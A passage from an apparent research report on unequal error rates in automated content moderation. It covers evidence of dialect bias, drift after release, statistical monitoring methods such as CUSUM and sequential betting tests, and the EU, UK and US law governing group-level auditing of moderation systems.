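The first finding is the most secure because several methods with different weaknesses produced it. Lee and colleagues did not rely on anyone's memory, and Haimson and colleagues did not have to assume that a platform would use a particular algorithm. We still don't know how many of these posts an automated system removed without help from a user or a reviewer.

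Many laboratory studies have found a bias in how classifiers treat AAE, but the evidence from live platforms is weaker. Sap and colleagues used real tweets but flagged them with their own networks, not a platform's. The Instagram test involved a platform's real system, but dialect, topic, users' reports or differences in behaviour could explain its result. Because the bias appears in many classifiers, it probably affects some live decisions too, but the size of that effect is unknown.

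Most of the evidence from live platforms is also old for such a fast-changing technology. Facebook's research dates from 2019 and 2020, the Twitter sample dates from 2020 and 2021, and the newest models Lee and colleagues tested date from 2024 at the latest. The 2026 complaints concern current systems, but they are the weakest evidence. Better language models may have corrected some of the old errors, especially those caused by judging words without context, and may have introduced new ones.

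Platforms already hold most of the data an investigator would need to trace the source of a gap between groups. For each removal, their logs can record whether a model or a user flagged the post, what score it received, which version of the model and policy applied, and whether a person confirmed the decision. With these records and a labelled sample that includes posts left up, an investigator could estimate how much of the gap comes from users' reports, the model and the reviewers.

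## Monitoring group disparities after release

An audit describes a moderation system as it was when the auditor drew the sample. The users, their language, the rules and the model can all change afterwards, and any of these changes can alter the system's error rates. Because of this drift, as engineers call it, passing a test at release is weak evidence that the system will treat two groups alike months later.

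### How a gap can open after release

Suppose a system removes 2% of each group's harmless posts at release, and group B writes a fifth of all harmless posts. A new slang word then spreads to 30% of group B's harmless posts. The classifier misclassifies the word as an insult, which raises the removal rate for those posts by 3 percentage points. Group B's false positive rate rises to 2.9%, but the overall rate rises only to 2.18%, so a platform that monitored only the overall rate would probably miss the change.

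A new rule can have the same effect immediately. Suppose the hypothetical platform where only group B may use a slur it has reclaimed had originally banned the slur for everyone. The classifier removes 42% of posts containing the slur and 2% of the rest, so under that ban B's false positive rate would have been 2%. When the platform lets B use the word, the rate doubles to 4%. The posts and the classifier have not changed, but 420 removals in every 20,000 of B's posts now count as mistakes.

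Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, describe these two cases as different kinds of drift. In "virtual" drift, people write different posts, but the right decision about a given post stays the same. In "real" drift, the right decision itself changes, for example because of a new law or a stricter policy. New training examples can correct virtual drift. After real drift, the developer also has to relabel old examples, because some of their labels are now wrong.

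Models change too, sometimes without notice. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) did the rescoring that moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic on Perspective, and reported it in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. They also rescored the output of a language model that other researchers had evaluated months before. The text was the same, but its average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, and they found no announcement explaining the difference.

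Switching models can change which mistakes a platform makes, even if the two models usually agree. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 and Gemma 4 made mostly the same decisions. But Gemini labelled many posts as merely rude, and some as safe, that Gemma had labelled intolerant or threatening. If a platform removes threats but not rudeness, switching from Gemma to Gemini would leave up more of these posts, and the groups they attack would notice first.

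### What researchers have measured

There is good evidence that moderation models become less accurate over time, but much less evidence about how this affects different groups.

Justen and colleagues studied 256,173 comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020, along with its moderators' decisions. They trained one classifier on comments from before November 2019 and another on a sample from the whole period, then tested both on the same later comments. The first classifier's F1 was 0.04 lower than the second's in November 2019 and about 0.1 lower from March 2020 onwards. The pandemic had changed what people wrote about. The word "corona" appeared 123 times in January and February and 3,019 times in March and April.

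These classifiers relied on counts of words and short phrases, but language models can also perform worse on newer posts. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on the 2017 posts to 0.60 on the 2022 posts.

Most of that fall probably came from hateful posts being rarer in the 2022 sample, not from GPT-4o handling newer language worse. One of the other models seems to have labelled no posts as hateful, and its scores imply that hateful posts made up about half of the 2017 sample but about 30% of the 2022 sample. When hateful posts become rarer, F1 for them falls because false positives make up a larger share of the posts a model flags. If GPT-4o's error rates had stayed the same, its F1 would still have fallen to about 0.64. A platform should therefore monitor error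 rates instead of F1.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined synonym. GPT-4o's decision changed for 9.4% of the sentences. Replacing one familiar word with another might also change some decisions, so the novelty of the words may not explain all of these changes.

Neither study compared groups of authors. The best measurements of fairness drift come from models that predict the outcomes of surgery. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on operations in US veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, using 1.57 million further operations.

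The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but it fell further for Black patients, which widened the gap. Its specificity (100% minus the false positive rate) followed the same pattern. The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models.

Davis and colleagues also tested recalibrating the models whenever their predictions became unreliable for patients overall. Recalibrating the readmission model returned its accuracy gap between women and men to about its original size. Recalibrating the pneumonia model improved accuracy for both Black and white patients but did not close the gap between them. It also improved the reliability of its risk estimates more for men, who had 91% of the operations, than for women. An update that helps on average can therefore leave a gap in place or widen it, which is a good reason to check every update by group.

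A gap can also narrow without any change to the algorithm. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) examines property assessments in Cook County, Illinois, where officials had long overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones. Between 2017 and 2022, prices in the county's southern suburbs nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. The official values stayed fixed between assessments, so these price changes corrected nearly a fifth of the unfairness before anyone revised the values.

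Liu concludes that auditors should run checks when the market moves instead of on fixed dates. For moderation, this would mean extra checks during elections, protests and other events that quickly change what people post.

Examples from surgery and house prices show that fairness drift happens, but not how common or large it is in moderation. No one seems to have published a series of false positive rates by race, age or gender from a live moderation system. The case for monitoring therefore depends partly on inference from the fact that language and models change quickly in moderation, groups write differently, and systems already react to those differences.

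### A monitoring procedure

Each week, the platform draws a random sample of posts from each group, including posts it left up, and records each post's chance of selection. As in a single audit, it can sample removed posts more heavily and weight the results to correct for this. Because abuse is rare, the platform may have to combine several weeks of samples to get a useful estimate of the miss rate for each group attacked.

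People then label the posts without seeing what the system decided or knowing which week each post comes from. The platform can include some repeated posts from earlier months to check whether the labellers' standards have changed. It also has to recheck its method of inferring groups, since a dialect model built on old tweets becomes outdated.

Next, the platform estimates each group's false positive rate and miss rate and applies an alarm rule that it wrote down in advance. If it chose the rule after seeing the results, it could explain away any unwelcome gap.

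A named person must be responsible for responding to the alarm within a set time, and must have the authority to pause the system or restore an earlier version. The platform must therefore keep the previous model, prompt, thresholds and policy text ready to use.

A rollback helps only if an update caused the problem. If the cause is new slang, the earlier version will probably make the same mistakes or worse ones. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that people who maintain benchmarks keep a fixed control set of texts and rescore it regularly, and a platform can use the same method to check whether its own system has changed. If decisions on the control set have changed, the model, the prompt or a threshold has changed, and a rollback is a sensible first step. If those decisions are the same but the gap on live posts has grown, the posts, the users or their reporting habits have probably changed.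 The platform then needs fresh labels and perhaps a new model, and can send the affected posts to human reviewers in the meantime.

It is harder to decide how large a gap justifies switching a system off. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, which concerns medicine, lists this as an unsolved problem. Davis and colleagues mention a sepsis warning model that was temporarily disabled because it raised 43% more alerts early in the pandemic. Switching off a moderation system would protect harmless posts but could expose people to abuse, so the platform should decide beforehand what will replace it.

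### Why appeals are not enough

Platforms already receive appeals, so monitoring them would be much cheaper than labelling random samples. But groups may differ in how often they appeal. In the numerical example, the platform wrongly removes 1,520 of group A's posts and 760 of group B's. Suppose group A appeals 20% of these removals, while group B, expecting to lose, appeals only 5%. Even if reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they restore 304 of A's posts and 38 of B's. That is 0.4% of A's harmless posts and 0.2% of B's, so the platform appears to treat A worse, even though it wrongly removes a larger share of B's harmless posts.

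Trends in appeals can mislead as well. Appeals can rise because the platform made the appeal button more visible, or fall because people gave up on appealing, even if the quality of its decisions hasn't changed. Weighting cannot correct this, because nobody knows how likely each removal was to lead to an appeal. Appeals also don't include abuse that the system missed. They are still useful for finding new kinds of mistake, which the platform can then measure in a random sample.

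### The problem with testing every week

An obvious alarm rule is to run a standard significance test each week and respond whenever the result is significant at the 5% level. If nothing has changed and there is no gap, each test still has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one in a year of independent tests is

1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup> = 0.93

or 93%. On average, the platform would get 2.6 false alarms a year for each pair of groups it compared. If it tested 90 combinations of race, gender and age, it would get about 234.

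One correction divides the 5% by 52, so each test must be significant at about the 0.1% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5%, but a single week's gap has to be about 70% larger to count as significant. The platform also has to know in advance how many tests it will run.

### Sequential tests

A sequential test lets an auditor check the results after every post and stop at any time without losing control of false alarms. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, designed one for group fairness. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the system is unfair. The auditor takes harmless posts in pairs, one from each group, and after each pair multiplies the gambler's money by

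1 + λ(*r*<sub>B</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>)

where *r* is 1 if the system removed that group's post and 0 if it did not. The stake λ can depend only on earlier pairs. If λ is 0.3, a pair in which the system removed only B's post multiplies the money by 1.3, and a pair in which it removed only A's multiplies it by 0.7. All other pairs leave it unchanged.

If the system removes both groups' harmless posts at the same rate, these two outcomes are equally likely, so the gambler's money stays at 1 unit on average. At most 5% of such gamblers can ever reach 20 units, because if more did, their money alone would raise the average above 1. This result is called Ville's inequality. An auditor who raises an alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however often they check.

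Suppose the system has removed only B's post in 20 pairs and only A's in 6. The gambler has 1.3<sup>20</sup> × 0.7<sup>6</sup>, or about 22 units, so the alarm sounds. With false positive rates of 2% and 4%, reaching an alarm would take roughly 900 pairs on average. The fixed-size audit needed about 1,140 harmless posts per group for an 80% chance of finding the same gap. However, the 900 figure assumes a stake of 0.3, which is close to the best for a gap of this size, and the auditor would not know the size in advance. In the actual method, the stake is set from earlier results, which takes extra posts.

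Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with repeated standard tests on credit, census and health insurance data, but not on moderation data. The standard tests raised far more false alarms than intended unless they were corrected for repetition, and the corrected tests were usually slower than the betting test to detect unfairness. When the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through, the betting test detected the change and stayed within its guaranteed false alarm rate.

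An auditor who wants to ignore tiny gaps can subtract a tolerance from each result. The gambler then splits the money between two games, one for a gap in each direction, and the alarm level doubles to 40. This slows detection. If the true gap is 2 points, a tolerance of 1 point would require at least about four times as many posts.

The test also works when some posts are more likely to be sampled than others, as long as the auditor knows each post's probability of selection. It can therefore use the weekly samples described above but not appeals, where those probabilities are unknown. Its main weakness for monitoring is that it may miss a gap that opens and then closes.

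*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) adapts sequential testing for outsiders who can only submit texts to a system and see its answers. The method is designed to test whether a gap between groups exceeds a set tolerance, using as few queries as possible. It can also use the system's scores if the operator reveals them. It could reduce the number of queries needed for repeated audits, but it assumes that the model stays fixed during each audit and isn't designed to detect a change partway through.

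### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a simple way to detect small gaps that persist. Each week, the platform calculates

new total = max(0, old total + gap − allowance)

The allowance is the gap the platform is willing to ignore, and an alarm sounds when the total reaches a set level. The table shows five weeks with an allowance of 0.75 percentage points and an alarm level of 2.

| Week | Gap (points) | Gap minus allowance | Total |
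|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.85 | 2.30 |

The alarm sounds in week five, although no single week's gap reached 2 points. Because the total cannot fall below zero, a long fair period doesn't delay a later alarm. This version detects only gaps that disadvantage group B, so the platform needs a second total for gaps that disadvantage group A.

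The allowance and the alarm level have to suit the sample size. If both groups' true false positive rate is 2% and people label 1,140 harmless posts from each group every week, the measured gap will typically be wrong by about 0.6 percentage points, and false alarms will be extremely rare with the settings in the table. With only 300 harmless posts per group each week and the same settings, the typical error is about 1.1 points, and the platform can expect roughly one false alarm a year.

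Choosing the allowance is also a judgement about fairness. Without random error, a steady gap of 1 point would trigger the alarm in week eight, but a steady gap of 0.7 points would never trigger it. In the numerical example, group B would lose 133 harmless posts in every 100,000 posts on the platform with a 0.7-point gap.

Narla tested a CUSUM monitor on 21 combinations of models and data sets after adjusting the models' thresholds to treat groups more equally. The monitor flagged nine combinations within two steps because the adjustment had left a gap of at least 10 points between groups. Narla then simulated the gap gradually returning towards its original size. The monitor flagged five more combinations after seven or eight steps and never flagged the other seven.

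Narla chose the size of each simulated change, so the experiment shows how the monitor behaves but not how often real systems drift. The monitor's settings would also be far too lenient for moderation, because it counted only gaps above 11 points and would miss the 2-point gap in the numerical example.

CUSUM reacts quickly to a recent change but will eventually raise a false alarm, whereas the betting test limits the chance of ever raising one. A platform could use CUSUM to decide when to investigate, then run a betting test on fresh posts to check whether the gap is real.

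### Stream monitors

Stream monitors are programs that check a rule each time a new event arrives. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) wrote fairness rules in RTLola, a language for such programs, in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*. The monitor links events about the same person or case, updates each group's rates and raises an alarm if the difference between groups exceeds a limit. In moderation, the events would be a post, the system's decision and the label a person later gives the post.

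The researchers replayed data from COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Each prediction covers two years, so the first outcomes took that long to arrive. Within a month after that, the monitor had detected a gap of more than 10 points between the false positive rates for Black and white defendants. Moderators can label a post within days, so a platform wouldn't have to wait nearly as long.

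Early estimates based on a few cases vary widely, so the monitor adds some imaginary cases to steady them:

estimated rate = (removals + prior × confidence) / (posts + confidence)

The prior is the rate that the user expects, and the confidence is the number of imaginary cases. In a simulation of a company that hired 50% of men and 20% of women, a prior of 50% and a confidence of 24 gave steady alarms after about 85 time steps. The same settings gave no alarms for a company that hired 50% of each group.

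The prior has to be realistic, especially if the groups differ in size. Suppose a platform removes 2% of harmless posts from both groups, and the monitor has processed 4,000 harmless posts from group A and 1,000 from group B. With a prior of 50% and a confidence of 100, which the researchers used for COMPAS, the estimated rates would be 3.2% for A and 6.4% for B. This prior adds 50 imaginary removals to each group, which raises the smaller group's estimate much more and creates a gap where none exists. With a prior of 2%, both estimates would be correct.

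Unlike the betting test, these alarms have no guaranteed limit on how often they are false. In 2,000 simulated university application rounds, one choice of settings produced 1,031 alarms about a method designed to accept women and men at equal rates. Baumeister and colleagues suggest choosing the settings by simulation, which a platform could do with its own past data.

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) made the approach easier to use. It plots the rates as they change and allows shorter rules, cutting one part of the COMPAS rule from 30 lines to 13. It can also calculate rates over a recent period, which reveals drift sooner. If a system was fair for 50 weeks and then developed a 2-point gap, an average over its whole history would take another 50 weeks to reach 1 point, while an average over the latest eight weeks would take four.

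The researchers connected FairMon to a public database in which large platforms report their moderation decisions in the European Union. In December 2025, the Google Play store consistently automated more than 90% of its reported decisions on Italian and English content. For German content, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends, perhaps because fewer German-speaking moderators were working.

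This real moderation data shows how quickly the treatment of a language can change. If automated decisions about German are less accurate than human ones, German speakers face more mistakes at weekends, and a platform that sampled only weekday posts would miss them. But the database does not show whether each decision was correct or which posts the platform left up, so nobody can calculate error rates from it.

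### Objections to continuous monitoring

Labelling is the largest cost. If three people each label 2,400 posts a week, 1,200 from each of two groups, at 30 seconds per post, they spend about 3,120 hours a year in total, roughly the work of two full-time employees. A large platform can easily afford this, but a small forum can't. Labelling also puts the people who do it at risk. Pozzobon and colleagues warn that exposure to highly toxic content can cause lasting psychological harm.

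A platform can detect some warning signs without labelling posts. Justen and colleagues found that the vocabulary of two sets of comments became less similar as the time between them increased. A platform could automatically track each group's vocabulary and scores, and label more posts when either shifts. This tracking would not detect a change in the rules or in what a familiar word means, so it can reduce routine labelling but not replace it.

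A more serious objection is that the reviewers may be biased themselves. If they share the system's bias, the monitor will keep missing it. A change of reviewers can also look like drift, because groups judge the same comment differently, as Chen and Lee found. Having the new team relabel some old posts would show whether the two teams judge differently, but only people who know the dialect or community could say which team was right.

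Monitoring requires sensitive information for longer than a single audit does. Even if a volunteer panel releases only group totals, repeated releases can reveal information about individuals. If one person leaves the panel between two weekly reports, the difference between the totals may expose that person's data unless the random noise is large enough to hide it. Each weekly report therefore needs more noise than a one-time report for the same protection, which makes small gaps between groups harder to detect. Monthly or quarterly totals may be a better compromise.

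Small groups are difficult to monitor. Davis and colleagues had data on more than 1.7 million operations but could compare only Black and white patients by race, because the other groups were too small once divided by quarter. If a platform can label only 19 harmless posts a week from a group, collecting the roughly 900 needed for the betting test would take 47 weeks. Ferrara uses the term "no-power zone" for cases where there is too little data to detect unfairness. A monitor should label such results inconclusive, because a pass would suggest that someone had checked and found no problem.

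An alarm is useless if nobody acts on it. Staff learn to ignore alarms when too many are false, which is a practical reason to prefer CUSUM or a sequential test to weekly significance tests. A reliable alarm can also fail if the people who receive it have no power to act on it. According to the employees who spoke to NBC, Facebook's managers responded to evidence of racial bias on Instagram by stopping the research. Reporting alarms to someone outside the team that built the system would make such a response harder.

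A platform can also meet its target while the harm continues. It can close the gap by wrongly removing more of group A's posts, and group B's false positive rate can fall because discouraged users have stopped posting about racism. The platform could also keep mistakes out of the count by demoting harmless posts (showing them to fewer people) instead of removing them. To catch these cases, monitoring should cover demotions and include each group's error rates and number of posts as well as the gap.

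Most of these objections affect how a platform should monitor more than whether it should. A small forum that rarely changes its software could reasonably label a sample twice a year and after every new model or rule. A large platform that frequently updates its models has a much weaker excuse for relying on an old audit, because it has enough posts and money to run a new one, and any update could create a new disparity.

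## What the law requires and restricts

None of the main laws on content moderation in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom explicitly requires a platform to measure its errors by race, age or gender. As of December 2026, EU law comes closest, because it requires the largest platforms to assess whether their moderation threatens the right to non-discrimination. American law gives users very little protection against biased moderation. All three legal systems limit how a platform may look for and reduce differences in error rates between groups.

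### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the Council of the European Union adopted in 2022, is the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 14 requires platforms to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to users' fundamental rights.

It is unsettled whether Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids unequal false positive rates across groups. On the stricter reading it can, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a right to non-discrimination and the DSA's preamble calls for non-discriminatory moderation. On the narrower reading, a platform must consider that right but need not achieve equal results. In support of the narrower reading, the preamble is not binding by itself, and the Charter mainly binds EU institutions and governments. But Article 14 applies to companies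 directly, so the stricter reading seems more convincing when a platform knows about a gap and could easily reduce it.

Users also have individual rights. Under Article 17, a platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, must explain why and disclose any use of automation. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had broken this rule by restricting a user's visibility without a proper explanation. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain for free, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. People who reported illegal content can complain too, so the right covers failures to remove content as well as wrongful removals. Users can then go to a certified dispute body, but its decisions do not bind the platform.

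These rights help correct individual mistakes, but an author who receives an explanation cannot tell from it whether the platform would have treated another group's post differently.

### Error rates, risk assessments and outside scrutiny

Article 15 requires yearly reports on moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated systems. Small companies are exempt. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break these figures down by official EU language. The breakdown could reveal poor performance in Maltese, but not in a dialect or in languages that are not official in the EU, such as Arabic and Turkish. The platform in the numerical example could report its overall false positive rate without disclosing that group B's is twice group A's.

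In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, a former data scientist at the design company Canva, calls the accuracy figures published so far "essentially meaningless". Davy argues that the DSA mostly requires counts of removals and appeals because companies were already publishing these. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced standard templates for transparency reports, but Davy says it did not define the measures.

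The largest platforms must also assess "systemic risks" at least once a year. Article 34 of the DSA includes risks to non-discrimination and requires platforms to consider how their moderation systems affect these risks. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA.

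Neither article specifies which statistics a platform must collect. A regulator could argue that diligently assessing discrimination requires comparing groups, while a platform could reply that the law lets it choose the method. Platforms must also carry out a new assessment before introducing a function likely to have a "critical impact" on these risks. Replacing most human reviewers with AI would probably qualify, but a routine model update might not, even though it could create a disparity between groups.

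Independent auditors must check each of these platforms every year. If their opinion is not fully positive, the platform has one month to either adopt a plan for following their recommendations or justify not following them. The auditors assess whether the platform complies with the DSA, so they might not measure error rates by group.

Article 40 gives outsiders a better chance of finding a disparity. Regulators can demand data and an explanation of how an algorithm works and how the company tested it. Researchers can apply for internal data to study systemic risks if they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. A platform may ask to change a request because it does not have the data, and a company that has never estimated its users' race could truthfully give that reason. Researchers could avoid this problem by requesting samples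 of posts that were removed and posts that were left up, then sorting them by dialect themselves.

Enforcement has begun. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for restricting researchers' access to public data.

### Whether moderation is "high-risk" under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. One duty is post-market monitoring, which requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. The high-risk list covers uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing, but not ordinary content moderation, so the monitoring duty does not apply to it. Liu points out that even where the duty does apply, the Act does not specify what should trigger a review. The high-risk rules have been delayed until 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

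Software that estimates age from a face is harder to classify. The high-risk list includes systems that use biometric data to sort people by protected attributes, and the Charter prohibits age discrimination. However, the Act's definition of these systems excludes sorting that is "ancillary to another commercial service" and strictly necessary for technical reasons (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A platform could argue that an age check is ancillary to its social network, but a critic could reply that the check is not strictly necessary because users can prove their age in other ways.

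### Discrimination law in the EU and the UK

The EU's Race Equality Directive, adopted in 2000, forbids direct and indirect racial discrimination in services available to the public. A free social media account probably counts as a service, because the EU's Court of Justice has treated websites funded by advertising as services in other contexts.

Two of the court's decisions could support opposing arguments about proxies for ethnic origin, such as dialect. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company had placed its meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district. The court allowed a shopkeeper who was not Roma to rely on the directive, because the practice harmed her along with her Roma neighbours. By analogy, someone outside an ethnic group could complain about a penalty on that group's dialect if it harmed them too. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017), the court held that country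 of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin, and a platform could argue the same about dialect.

Protection is weaker for gender and age. The EU directive on sex discrimination in services excludes "the content of media and advertising", and it is unclear whether this covers social media posts. The EU's directive on age discrimination covers only employment, although some member states go further.

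In the UK, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits service providers from discriminating, directly or indirectly, by race, sex, age and other characteristics. Under-18s cannot bring age discrimination claims about services, so they could not use the Act to challenge a system that removes too many posts by people their age. It is unclear how far the Act applies to moderation that a foreign company carries out abroad.

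The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, handle complaints and have particular regard to freedom of expression. The regulator, Ofcom, must consider the accuracy and "lack of bias" of automated detection before recommending it in its codes, but the Act does not require companies to publish error rates by group. The Act also provides for the largest services to offer adults tools for filtering abuse based on race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability or gender reassignment, but not age.

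### Immunity and discrimination claims in the United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. It also protects good-faith decisions to remove material that the platform considers objectionable. Courts have generally applied it to removals as well as to posts left up.

A group of LGBTQ creators sued YouTube in 2019, alleging that it restricted their videos because of their identity. A federal court dismissed their First Amendment claim in 2021 because YouTube is a private company. In 2023 the court dismissed claims under state law, relying partly on section 230.

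Black and Hispanic creators brought a similar case against YouTube in 2020 under section 1981, a civil rights law that gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens. In 2023 the judge accepted that an algorithm could plausibly discriminate by race, but dismissed the case because comparing some of the plaintiffs' restricted videos with white creators' unrestricted ones did not adequately support their claim. A proper audit would have given them better evidence. But because section 1981 covers only intentional discrimination, even proof that YouTube wrongly restricted Black creators' videos twice as often as white creators' would not have been enough by itself.

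The limits of section 230 immunity are disputed. In 2008 an appeals court denied immunity to a housing website that made users state their sex and sexual orientation and then used the answers to match them. In 2024 another appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech, which the law does not protect. A plaintiff could argue that discriminatory moderation is also the platform's own conduct, while platforms reply that deciding what to remove is what a publisher does. So far, courts have usually accepted the platforms' argument in cases about removals.

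The First Amendment may protect platforms as well. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that choosing which posts to display can be protected expression. Justice Barrett, in a separate opinion, questioned whether that protection would still apply if a company told an AI to remove "hateful" content and left the judgement to the model. This question becomes more important as platforms rely more on language models for moderation.

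The federal government has retreated from enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such enforcement low priority. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations for organisations that receive federal money. Neither step repealed the statutes that allow disparate-impact claims in employment and housing, but those statutes do not cover ordinary moderation. The retreat makes another settlement like the one over Meta's housing ads unlikely. Court oversight of that settlement was due to end in June 2026, according to Liu.

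Colorado has also replaced its 2024 AI law, which would have required annual impact assessments and reasonable steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the governor signed the replacement on May 14. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*).

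Colorado's replacement law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and focuses on notice, explanations and human review (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It applies to "consequential decisions" in areas such as employment and education. Removing a post is unlikely to count as one, so the change has little direct effect on moderation. But the old law could have served as a model for rules that require repeated checks.

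### Inferring race for an audit

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing data about racial origin or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. This ban does not cover age or gender, so they are easier to use. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the ban also covers data that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly. It therefore probably covers an estimate of race attached to an account, but it may not cover a dialect score for an anonymous post.

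Until July 2026, the AI Act's exception for processing sensitive data to detect bias covered only providers of high-risk systems, which excluded most moderation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the exception to companies that develop or use other AI systems. They may now process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find or correct bias that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The new Article 4a explicitly does not oblige them to look for bias.

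The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also pseudonymise the sensitive data, restrict access to it, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A platform could meet the first condition by explaining that a swap test on invented posts cannot measure error rates on real ones.

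Two of these conditions complicate the methods described earlier. The ban on access by "other parties" could prevent a platform from sharing the data with an outside auditor. An auditor working under the platform's instructions might not count as another party, but a university doing its own research probably would. A survey like Instagram's avoids the problem if it relies on each participant's explicit consent instead of Article 4a.

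The deletion rule complicates continuous monitoring. On a strict reading, the platform must delete the data after correcting a gap and collect new data to check for another. On a looser reading, monitoring is part of detecting bias, so the platform can keep the data for a fixed period. Drawing a new sample for each check would satisfy both readings.

The AI Act bans the use of AI to infer individuals' race from biometric data such as their faces, with an exception for labelling lawfully acquired data sets. It is unclear whether the exception would cover an audit that sorted users' profile photos by race, so inferring race from surnames or dialect, or asking users in a voluntary survey, would be safer under this ban.

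The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 permits using racial data to monitor equality between groups, but not to make decisions about particular people. The United States has no general federal ban on inferring race, although many state privacy laws require consent to process racial data. Colorado's privacy rules also cover sensitive traits that a company infers.

### Setting thresholds by group

If a platform sets the removal threshold at 0.80 for group A and 0.90 for group B, it will remove a post that scores 0.85 only if its author belongs to group A. If the groups are racial, this looks like direct discrimination against group A, even though the platform set the thresholds to equalise false positive rates.

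EU and UK law generally do not allow a company to justify direct racial discrimination in services. Both allow "positive action" to overcome a group's disadvantage, but it is uncertain whether separate thresholds for different groups would qualify. The EU directive lets member states adopt such measures, so a private platform may need a national law that authorises them. The UK's Equality Act lets organisations take proportionate measures themselves, but a platform would find it hard to show that separate thresholds are proportionate if relabelling the training data could reduce the same gap without treating authors differently. UK law does allow a platform to justify direct age discrimination if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

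Article 4a allows companies to use sensitive data to correct bias, which could include choosing training examples. It doesn't clearly allow separate thresholds for different racial groups, which would require the platform to know every author's race for as long as the system runs. That is hard to reconcile with a temporary exception and a duty to delete the data.

In the United States, section 1981 also protects white people, so an author from group A could allege intentional discrimination. Since 1991, employment law has expressly prohibited using different cut-off scores for different races on job-related tests. No equivalent rule applies specifically to moderation, and section 230 might block the author's claim. Apart from that immunity, a deliberate attempt to close the gap is more legally suspect in the United States than the gap itself.

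Relabelling dialect posts, adding harmless examples or setting thresholds by language is legally safer, because the same rule applies to every author. In the United States, opponents could still argue that a neutral rule is unlawful if its purpose is to help a racial group. An appeals court rejected a similar argument about school admissions in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the question remains open nationally.

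A rule that lets only members of a group use a reclaimed slur has the same legal weakness as separate thresholds. Judging the conversation instead of the author would reduce the legal risk.

### Publishing group error rates

Publishing error rates by group is the easiest of these choices to defend legally. Privacy law does not normally restrict aggregate figures that cannot be used to identify anyone, but a platform should combine or withhold figures for very small groups.

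The main legal deterrent to publishing error rates by group is that they could become evidence against the company. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive, once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to prove that it did not discriminate. A published false positive rate of 4% for one ethnic group and 2% for another could be enough to shift the burden of proof in this way. In the United States, the same figures would be less useful to a claimant because they do not prove intent. But Section 230 would not protect a company that published false figures, because they would be its own statements.

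If publication is voluntary, companies with the worst results can stay silent. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) warns that efforts to remove bias give companies the power to define discrimination and decide when it has occurred. Outsiders could challenge those decisions if companies published their rates and explained how they identified the groups and labelled the posts.

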